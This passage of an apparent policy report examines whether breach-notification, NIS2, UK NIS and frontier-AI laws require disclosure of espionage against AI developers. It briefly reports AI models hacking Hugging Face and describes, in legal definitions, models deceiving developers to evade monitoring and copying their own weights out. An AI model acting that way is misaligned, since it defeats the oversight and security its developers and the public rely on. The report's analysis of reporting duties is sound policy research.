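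European authorities publish much less than American ones. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities cooperate, sometimes releases the number of breach reports, but the GDPR does not require anyone to publish the reports themselves. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues used the board's figures from February 2020 to compare countries. The Netherlands had 15,417 reports per 100,000 businesses and Italy had 141. They call the differences between countries puzzling and suggest that a high rate may reflect better detection or a habit of reporting out of caution. Without the individual reports, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or look for cases of espionage.

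### Estimating breaches from differences between state laws

Because breach laws differ between US states, researchers can estimate how many breaches those laws leave out of public view. In *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017) found that four states whose attorneys general published breach letters accounted for about 40% of the breaches publicly reported in 2014, but had only 14% of US firms. The most likely explanation is that the public hears about more breaches when a state publishes its letters.

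To test this, they used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 listed by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit. For each sector in each state, they divided the number of breaches by the number of organizations, then used a regression to compare these rates under different legal provisions. The method assumes that organizations in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. If so, any remaining difference in the rates comes from the laws or from the other factors they checked, such as crime and income.

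The table gives the estimated change in publicly reported breaches under each provision. The estimates in the last column exclude the finance and business sectors, where many firms operate in several states.

| Provision | All sectors | Without finance and business |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives and publishes notices | +43% | +28% (not significant) |
| Attorney general receives but does not publish them | +5% (not significant) | −12% (not significant) |
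| Company must notify credit agencies | +34% | +24% |
| Risk-of-harm test | −21% | +2% (not significant) |

The first two rows suggest that reporting to a state official adds little to public knowledge unless the official publishes the report. Limits on fines and the right of individuals to sue had no clear effect either.

Bisogni and colleagues then estimated what would have happened in 2015 if every state had published its notices, required companies to notify credit agencies, and had no harm test. Their model predicts 1,264 publicly reported breaches, compared with the actual 781. The difference of 483 estimates how many breaches weaker laws kept from the public that year. It leaves out breaches that companies illegally concealed or never detected, and all thefts that involved no personal data.

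The estimate for the harm test is the least reliable. The effect disappears when Bisogni and colleagues remove finance and business, although they call their results robust. In a version of the model that lets effects differ by sector, states with a harm test have about half as many reported breaches in "retail and other business", the category that would probably include an AI company. So the test may matter mainly for businesses in that category. But the list places each breach in the state where the company has its headquarters, while the legal duties depend on where the affected people live. That mismatch is worst for large companies with customers across the country, and it could distort the result for this sector.

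Even the higher figure of 1,264 is small by European standards. The Dutch authority received 2,300 breach reports in the first quarter of 2017 alone. Many may have been trivial, since in Europe a single letter sent to the wrong address can count as a breach. But a regulator can receive this many reports without the public seeing them.

### Reporting delays after 2017

Avanzi and colleagues used lists from state attorneys general to study how long breaches take to come to light. They looked at breaches from 2012 to 2021 in eight states that publish both the date of each breach and the date it was reported. They measured the delay from the earliest date on which the breach could have occurred.

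The researchers arranged the breaches in a type of table that insurers use, with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for each quarter in which reports arrived. Older rows are nearly complete, but recent rows have gaps where reports have yet to come in. The researchers filled these gaps by projecting the pattern of earlier reports forward, while allowing that pattern to change over time.

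Reporting delays grew after 2017 in three of the four states with the most data. For breaches affecting at least 500 Californians, the average delay rose from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.1 in early 2017 and 3.4 in late 2021. For small breaches in Indiana, it was steady at 2.2 quarters until late 2017 and reached 2.9 by mid-2021. Maine's delays also lengthened, while Montana's shortened slightly. Across the states, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021.

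These delays can hide a trend. Raw counts seemed to show a decline in breaches after 2020, but the number rose once the researchers added the reports they expected to arrive later. The correction assumes that the share of breaches eventually reported stays constant, and it doesn't include breaches that companies will never report to an attorney general.

The study cannot show whether companies had become slower to detect breaches or to report them, because most states do not publish the date of discovery. In the 2014 letters that Bisogni and colleagues examined, companies sent notice an average of 102 days after the breach and 44 days after discovering it, so more than half of the delay seems to have come before discovery. A 30-day deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the time between discovery and notice.

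## NIS2 and other duties to report to governments

Some laws require companies to report serious cyber incidents to a government agency, which usually keeps the reports confidential. These laws are meant to protect services that a society depends on, such as electricity, hospitals and cloud computing. The broadest is NIS2 (for "network and information systems"), a directive the EU adopted in December 2022 to replace a narrower one from 2016. The duty to report under NIS2 applies whether or not an incident involves personal data, and for some digital companies it explicitly covers the theft of trade secrets.

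### Which organizations NIS2 covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) lists 18 sectors. Eleven are "sectors of high criticality", including energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. The other seven include food, chemicals, some manufacturing, online platforms and research. An organization in any of these sectors must report significant incidents if it is medium-sized or larger and provides services or operates in the EU. Some smaller organizations must also report, such as those that run the internet's address system. Banks and other financial companies mostly report under a separate EU regulation, DORA.

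NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and member states may set stricter requirements. The reporting duty can therefore differ somewhat between countries.

### What makes an incident significant

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A spy who copies files has compromised their confidentiality, so the theft is an incident. But organizations have to report only significant incidents. Under Article 23, an incident is significant if it meets either of these tests:

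- It has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption of the organization's services or financial loss for the organization.
- It has affected, or could affect, other people or organizations by causing them considerable damage.

A ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital's computers clearly meets both. The theft of research is a harder case. The victim could lose money if a competitor used the research, and the directive sets no minimum loss. But Article 23 also describes significant incidents as those with a significant impact on the provision of services, and a company whose services kept running normally could argue that the theft had no such impact.

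### The 24-hour, 72-hour and one-month reports

The company reports to its country's incident response team, a public body that helps organizations deal with intrusions, or to another authority that the country has chosen. It has three deadlines:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, it sends an early warning. This indicates whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
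- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces of the intruder that it has found.
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report on the incident, its likely cause and the company's response. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of having dealt with the incident.

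The response team should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if possible, and the company can ask it for technical help. Reporting does not in itself increase the company's legal liability.

The company does not have to say who it thinks was responsible. The final report must give the type of threat or the root cause, which could just be a stolen login. An authority could receive all three reports without learning that the incident was espionage, although its analysts might recognize the intruder from the technical traces.

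EU rules also define when the digital companies described below count as aware of an incident. A company must promptly assess any suspicious event, including one it hears about from a customer, an authority or a journalist. It counts as aware once this first assessment leaves it reasonably certain that a significant incident has occurred. This leaves less room for delay than the SEC rule, although neither deadline starts running if an analyst wrongly dismisses the alert.

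### When stolen trade secrets are a trigger

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out more precise tests for when an incident at certain digital companies is significant. The companies include providers of cloud computing, data-center services, content delivery networks, managed IT and security services, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. An incident at one of them is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets.

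Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished training methods and model weights would almost certainly qualify. The regulation sets no minimum value for the stolen secrets. Because it covers incidents "capable of causing" such a theft, a company has to report if the intruder could have copied trade secrets, even if it has lost its old logs and cannot prove that the intruder copied anything.

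Some of the regulation's other tests could also apply to espionage:

- An incident is significant if it could cause a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Fees for lawyers and forensic investigators count toward the loss, so a long investigation could pass this threshold by itself.
- Suspected malicious access is significant if it could cause severe disruption. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an intruder who takes up a position in a network in order to disrupt services later.
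- A cloud provider must report if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data related to its service. If a spy broke into a cloud provider and copied an AI developer's weights from its servers, the provider would probably have to report the theft even if the developer did not.

### Whether an AI developer falls in scope

NIS2's lists of sectors do not mention AI developers. The most likely way for one to fall in scope is as a cloud provider. The directive defines a cloud service as one that enables on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. Its preamble counts software and applications among those resources and lists software as a service as a type of cloud service. A company that sells access to its models over the internet arguably fits this description, though it could object that its customers only send requests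 to a model and do not administer any computing resources.

An AI company that counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 has to report stolen trade secrets even if it has no office in the EU. Cloud providers based outside the EU that offer services there must appoint a representative in a member state, and they then fall under that state's jurisdiction.

An AI developer might instead count as a research organization, which NIS2 defines as one whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. This would matter less for reporting, because the Commission's regulation does not cover research organizations, and a theft would have to be reported only if it met the general tests in Article 23. Research organizations also fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they are established, so a lab that does all its research in California would probably have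 no duty to report. Building its own data centers would not bring a developer into scope either, since NIS2 excludes data centers that a company runs for its own purposes.

The position is clearer for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services in Europe. Their size makes it easier to treat a theft of AI research as immaterial under the SEC rule, but does not affect the trade-secret trigger in the Commission's regulation. They might still avoid having to report, because the duty falls on individual legal entities. A corporate group could argue that the stolen secrets belonged to a research subsidiary rather than the one that provides the cloud service.

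If a national authority treated the company in the invented case as a cloud provider, the company would have to send the early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that an intruder could have copied its research files. A government would then know about a theft that breach laws do not cover and that the SEC rule might allow the company to keep quiet about.

### When an authority may inform the public

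The public might not hear of it. Article 23 allows, but does not require, the response team or authority to inform the public about a significant incident, or to order the company to do so, after consulting the company. They can do this when people need to know in order to prevent an incident or deal with one under way, or when disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. They have little reason to warn anyone about a completed theft of research, and an authority that hopes to keep watching the spy may decide that the public interest favors silence.

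Where appropriate, the company must tell its customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the service they receive. Theft of research would not usually harm that service.

Even other governments may receive few details. When an authority tells another member state about an incident, it must protect the company's commercial interests and the confidentiality of what the company reported. Every three months, each country sends anonymized totals to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which shares its findings with national officials every six months.

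### Proposals to change EU incident reporting

A European company may have to report a single intrusion separately under NIS2, the GDPR and other laws. In 2025, the Commission proposed a single reporting portal as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the portal would also take reports under DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products.

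NIS2's rules on what triggers a report, what it must contain and when it is due would stay the same, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys. ENISA would run the portal and forward each report to the national authorities that receive such reports now. Companies might report more reliably if reporting took less work, but the portal would not give the public a right to read what they send.

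The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their next step was to negotiate a final text with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### What UK companies reported in 2024

The UK still has regulations based on the EU's first NIS directive, and a recent study shows that the public learns little from this kind of reporting. Operators of essential services must tell their sector's authority about incidents with "a significant impact on the continuity" of those services. The authorities pass the reports to GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law.

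Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, avoided this exemption by sending 22 freedom-of-information requests to the sector authorities instead. They sent the requests in September 2025 and had answers by late November. The authorities had received 103 reports under the regulations in 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity. Most of the rest were presumably other failures, such as power cuts. Ali and Hicks both work at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, funded their research.

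| Sector | All reports | Cyber reports | What the authority revealed about the cyber reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, Scotland | 34 | 7 | Five came from one supplier's breach; the others were an infected website and suspicious activity that led staff to shut down servers |
| Northern Ireland, all sectors | 33 | 8 | None was a direct attack on the organization that reported it |
| Transport, England and Wales | 11 | 3 | Refused to give the type of attack |
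| Water, England and Wales | 9 | 3 | Refused, citing national security |
| Health, England | 6 | 5 | All ransomware |
| Digital service providers | 5 | 2 | Intruders exploited software flaws |
| Digital infrastructure | 4 | 2 | Both were floods of traffic meant to overload a service |
| Civil aviation | 1 | 0 | |
| Energy; water in Scotland | 0 | 0 | |

Ali and Hicks compared the 30 cyber reports with the 89 incidents the NCSC classed as "highly significant" or "significant" in its 2024 reporting year. They concluded that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents. They think under-reporting is probably greater than this, because the NCSC's count rose to 204 the following year.

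They also give reasons for caution. The 30 reports are from calendar year 2024, whereas the NCSC's year ran from September 2023 to August 2024. The NCSC covers large organizations and government bodies outside the regulations, and it learns of incidents from other sources as well as mandatory reports. It classifies incidents differently from the sector authorities, whose thresholds vary. The study also covers only one year.

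Because of the difference in scope, many of the 89 victims may have had no duty to report under the regulations, so "under-reporting" may be too strong a word. But the two-thirds figure is right only if all 30 reports were among the NCSC's 89 incidents, which is unlikely. The five Scottish reports about one supplier concern a single breach, so the 30 reports cover at most 26 separate incidents. The infected website was showing links to adult content and mining cryptocurrency, so that incident was probably not nationally significant. At least one of the two cyber reports on digital infrastructure was voluntary. The regulations may therefore have captured fewer than a third of the NCSC's serious incidents.

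The comparison shows that even an official list can omit most serious incidents if its trigger and scope are narrow. It does not measure the disclosure rate (s), because both figures come from confidential reports and government casework.

### Why a continuity trigger misses espionage

A ransomware gang makes money by stopping its victim from working, so a successful attack on an essential service tends to meet a reporting test based on continuity of service. A careful spy keeps the service running, because any interruption might lead the victim to investigate and find the intruder.

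UK authorities' reporting thresholds make this worse. In English healthcare, they include any excess deaths or casualties, or more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. An intelligence agency could copy the medical records of every government minister without meeting either. Digital service providers must also report a loss of confidentiality, but only if it affects more than 15,000 UK users or does enough harm in some other way. A theft of the provider's own research might not affect any users.

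The reports match these incentives. Six health incidents in England met the threshold in 2024: five were ransomware and one was a power outage. Ali and Hicks estimate that ransomware accounted for 83% to 92% of the cyberattacks that significantly affected healthcare in Great Britain. Their estimate counts the Scottish supplier's breach, in which the attackers left a ransom note, five times. Counting it once would leave only eight incidents and lower the range to 75% to 88%.

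Ali and Hicks also examined 17 advisories that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in 2024, some of them with allied governments. Three did not describe real attacks by particular intruders. Of the other 14, five (36%) were about espionage, five were about ransomware, and four were about other intrusions or misused logins.

One set had no espionage and the other had 36%, which is suggestive, but the samples are tiny and differ in country and sector. CISA also chooses its subjects to help defenders, so 36% is not an estimate of how common espionage is. The advisories do show that government agencies knew of espionage campaigns serious enough to warn about, all of which a reporting system based on continuity could have missed.

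The UK government introduced a bill in November 2025 to extend the regulations to data centers, managed service providers and critical suppliers. It would require a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, with copies sent to GCHQ at the same time. It would also widen the definition of an incident to include events that could cause harm but have not yet done so. Ali and Hicks think these changes would fix many of the problems they found. The bill does not settle whether researchers could see the reports.

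### Confidential reports in the United States

Congress passed a similar law for US critical infrastructure in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The law responded to concerns raised by attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline operator, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

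These duties had not taken effect by November 2026, because CISA had not issued the final rule. CISA proposed a version in April 2024, and many commenters asked it to narrow the proposal. It then missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

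The proposed version of the rule would require companies to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, so it could apply to espionage that disrupts nothing. It might also cover large AI companies, because the US government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. Both points depend on the final text.

Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organizations can do so voluntarily, and a federal program can protect the information they submit from disclosure. An AI company could therefore tell CISA about a spy without creating a record that journalists could request.

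A standard clause in Defense Department contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, already gives contractors 72 hours after discovering a cyber incident to report it to the department, if the incident affects certain sensitive but unclassified defense information or the systems that hold it. The government must protect any information in the report that identifies the contractor against unauthorized release. An incident doesn't have to cause disruption to be reportable, so the clause suits espionage better than the UK regulations do. It may bind AI companies with defense contracts, depending on each contract's terms. Even then, a company might not have to report the theft of research files kept on a separate network from its defense work.

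Other federal agencies may soon have similar terms. According to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, government-wide rules for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information were close to completion in October 2026 and will also require reports within 72 hours.

### How much longer the official list can be

The NCSC received 1,957 tip-offs in its 2024 reporting year and handled 430 incidents, including the 89 it considered most serious. It also counted 347 incidents of data exfiltration. Its annual review gives these totals but does not break them down by type of attack. The EU publishes little more. Ali and Hicks note that its report on NIS incidents in 2024 attributed 51% to system failures and 37% to malicious actions, but did not break down the malicious actions by type of attack.

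Governments can therefore know of many more intrusions than the public. In the earlier numerical example, victims detected 20 intrusions and 2 became public. If the victims had reported 10 of the 20 to governments in confidence, governments would know of at least 10, but the public count (K) would still be 2. Governments might also know of some intrusions that the victims had not detected.

However, no single agency necessarily has the full list. An American AI company might report one intrusion to the FBI, another to the Defense Department and a third to an authority in Ireland. Even the combined list may include few cases of espionage against AI companies, because apart from newer laws aimed at AI developers, few of the duties in force clearly apply to a theft of research that disrupts nothing. To learn of such thefts, officials mostly depend on the company to volunteer the information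 or on their own intelligence.

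## Incident-reporting laws for AI developers

Unlike the rules described so far, which apply to companies in general, some newer laws apply only to public and private developers of the most advanced AI models. These laws require developers to report serious incidents to a government. California, New York and the European Union have such laws, and so does Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the state laws. The California and New York laws explicitly mention model weights, but they require a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

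### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the act's original text with one very close to California's.

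In the EU, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Act gives few details about reporting, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them. The code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way.

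| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Developers covered | Those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
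| Trigger for stolen weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration "that results in death or bodily injury" | The same words | Act: a serious incident, defined by its harm. Code: a "serious cybersecurity breach", including exfiltration of weights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Act: without undue delay. Code: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
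| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the freedom-of-information law | The Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets |
| What the public gets | Anonymized totals every year from 1 January 2027 | Anonymized totals every year from 1 January 2028 | No summary required |
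| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', so it covers more models.

In both states, every developer above the threshold must report, but only "large" developers can be fined for failing to. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A young company with an advanced model and modest sales could fail to report without risking the fine.

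### Model weights copied with no visible harm

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights of a company's best model. The company discovers the theft, but the model keeps running and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
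- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The theft does not fit the first kind of incident, because nobody has been hurt. It does not fit the second either, because the harm has to come from an incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A human spy copying a file is none of these. The value of the weights could still be high enough, since a catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, and a leading model's weights could plausibly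 be worth that much. But the company still has its weights, so it could argue that it has lost no property, and SB 53 excludes any fall in the value of its shares.

SB 53 therefore does not require the company to report the theft. Neither does the RAISE Act, which uses the same definitions. The laws might require a report if an AI model had carried out the theft on its own and the company concluded that it had lost $1 billion of property.

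The theft would become reportable later if, for example, criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient died. The developer would first have to learn that a copy of its model was involved, which would be difficult if the thief ran the copy on private computers.

The 24-hour deadline doesn't help much. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights does not normally count as one until somebody has been hurt. Read literally, the law would not require an urgent report of stolen weights that somebody was about to use in an attack, though a responsible company would presumably call the police anyway.

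In the EU, the answer depends on whether the developer has signed the code. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A silent theft of weights does not clearly cause any of these. The code goes further by giving a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt, and it names exfiltration of weights as an example. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also cites the five-day deadline.

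A company that has signed the code could still dispute that it must report the theft of a model. The code's deadlines apply when the involvement of the developer's model led to the breach. That clearly describes a model that copies itself to an outside server, but when a spy logs in with a stolen password, the model did not cause the theft. The code probably still covers such a theft, because it refers to exfiltration by others as well as by the model itself. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open. A developer that has not signed has only the Act's definition to apply, and could more easily conclude that it does not have to report.

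### Training methods read from internal chat

A spy who gets into an AI company's internal chat could read engineers' discussions of how they train their models. Those discussions could be worth more than the weights to a rival that wants to build its own models, because the weights only let it run the model it stole.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to report the theft of training methods, and the EU code probably doesn't either. The chat break-in and the theft of research files in the invented case might both be serious cybersecurity breaches in the ordinary sense, but neither involved a model. Of the laws that apply to private companies, NIS2 is the most likely to require a report, if the developer counts as a cloud provider.

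### A failed attempt

In the last case, the company catches an intruder who has entered its network but not reached the weights. None of the three laws requires a report. For weights, the state laws require one only if there was both actual access and an injury, and the EU code covers breaches that have occurred.

Developers can still report failed attempts voluntarily, but a count of required reports would not show how often spies tried.

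### Security promises and whistleblowers

Other provisions of the state laws might indirectly expose a theft. Large developers must describe in a published framework how they protect unreleased weights. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework or makes materially misleading statements about following it, so a company whose weights had recently been stolen would have to be careful about praising its security. If its framework promised to disclose such thefts, the state could enforce that promise, but neither law requires companies to make it.

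SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

SB 53's employee protections use a wider definition of a critical safety incident than its reporting rules do, one that includes a theft of weights that causes only property loss. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but does not change what the company must report. A company that keeps quiet about a theft that has hurt nobody has not broken its reporting duty. To be protected, an employee who wanted to reveal the theft would usually have to rely on the danger it posed.

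### What has been published so far

California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027, with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks these reports, showed none filed as of August 2026. New York's first report is due a year later. The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

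California's first total of reported incidents may be very low. The state said the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If an intrusion that both companies had publicly acknowledged did not count, there could be many serious incidents even if the total were zero. A total of zero would also not be evidence that developers had kept their weights safe, since it would leave out any theft that hurt nobody.

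Both states must omit from these reports anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Few companies train models this large, so readers might guess the victim even from an anonymized entry. To prevent this, an official could combine different kinds of incident into a single figure, but then the public would not learn whether any involved model weights.

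### Should the reports be public?

California's legislature had to justify keeping the reports from the public because the state constitution protects access to government records. It found that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Critics of the SEC rule similarly object that detailed public filings can help attackers, an objection that is strongest while an intrusion is under way.

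Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A developer that expects its report to reach customers, competitors and lawyers has reason to admit as little as possible, and SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened. If the report stays with the government, the company can more safely include its suspicions about who was responsible and what they took.

SB 53's stated purpose supports publishing incident reports. Its findings call for mandatory reporting to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, yet the law exempts the reports from public access. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Outside researchers can do little with that evidence if they cannot see it. Bisogni and colleagues found that, under state breach laws,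 reports to an official who did not publish them had no clear effect on how many breaches the public heard about.

Most arguments for secrecy are about details and timing, so they don't rule out a delayed annual count. A state could report, for example, that developers had told it of two thefts of model weights in the previous year, without naming the victims or describing the methods. The public could compare that figure with the cases it already knows about, though readers might guess the victims' identities.

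California may also share confidential reports with the federal government, and New York may share them with other public bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing could help officials connect related intrusions, but it would not tell the public about them.

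### Proposals for a duty to report stolen weights

Earlier bills in both states would have required reports in more cases. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report theft of weights, or unauthorized access to them, if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An earlier text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, likewise covered theft of weights that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers could have disputed whether a theft met this test, but the duty to report would not have depended on someone being hurt. New York's 2026 amendment replaced the test with California's narrower one.

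The Hugging Face intrusion led to new calls for a stronger law. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". The company had opposed SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November 2026, a state report recommended expanded safety-incident reporting, mandatory standards and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement's main proposals do not specifically mention theft of model weights.

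The simplest amendment would remove the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the reporting requirement for model weights. Developers would then have to tell California about every theft of a covered model's weights that they detected. They would also have to report minor lapses, such as an employee opening a file without permission, unless lawmakers limited the requirement to copying or to access by outsiders. They would still not have to report thefts of training methods.

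New York might not need another statute to make developers report stolen weights. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency, and this one arguably qualifies. California's law has no equivalent provision. It requires a yearly review of several definitions, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident".

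### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress could override these laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them and give the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

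Some federal proposals include reporting duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one that would require advanced AI developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A federal reporting duty would narrow the gap for espionage only if it covered thefts that injure no one. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, governments would lose few reports of stolen model weights, because the states require few now.

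A federal rule could also change who receives the reports. California may let developers comply with SB 53 by following a federal reporting rule that is at least equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. Incidents reported only to the federal government could then be missing from the state's yearly total. New York would require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

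SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer whose contract with an intelligence agency forbade it to tell outsiders about an intrusion might not have to report it to California, even if someone had been hurt.

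## How companies decide whether to disclose

Many disclosure laws leave the breached company to judge whether they apply. In the hypothetical case, a few executives and lawyers would make that judgment after the analyst escalated the suspicious downloads.

### Who decides, and with what information

Security staff supply the facts, and other people judge what those facts mean for the company. Munich Re, a reinsurer, describes the heads of security and technology as the contacts for the chief executive, the finance chief, the board's committees, the internal auditors and the investor relations team. The finance chief is most concerned with whether an incident is material to investors.

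Outside lawyers often run the investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites the security company CrowdStrike, which said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. The researchers also conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. One investigator told them that many of the emergency numbers on cyberinsurance policies go straight to a law firm.

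Most of the lawyers interviewed restrict strategic discussions to a "control group" of key decision makers. Employees who know the company's systems best may join a call to answer a question and then have to leave. This could matter a great deal in the hypothetical case, because the executives need to know how much of the company's lead depends on the stolen methods to judge whether the theft is material, and the researchers who could tell them may not know about the theft.

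The lawyers also decide what the investigators examine. Several investigators said they were wary of proposing extra tests, partly because they rely on the same law firms for future work. One lawyer said approvingly that the response companies the firm works with "don't turn over every single rock." A narrow investigation may be enough for ransomware, where the damage is obvious. But if a spy has been in the network for months, such an investigation could end before anyone finds out which files the spy copied. The executives would then be judging an intrusion with no known theft, which is much easier to call immaterial.

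### Why findings may go unwritten

Companies put lawyers in charge of intrusion investigations partly to keep the findings confidential. In the US, attorney-client privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyer out of court, and it can extend to an investigator the lawyer hires to help them give legal advice. Work-product immunity covers documents someone prepares because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither is certain to cover a forensic report, since a company would want to know how an intruder got in even if nobody sued. Courts consider who hired the investigators, who paid them and who read their conclusions.

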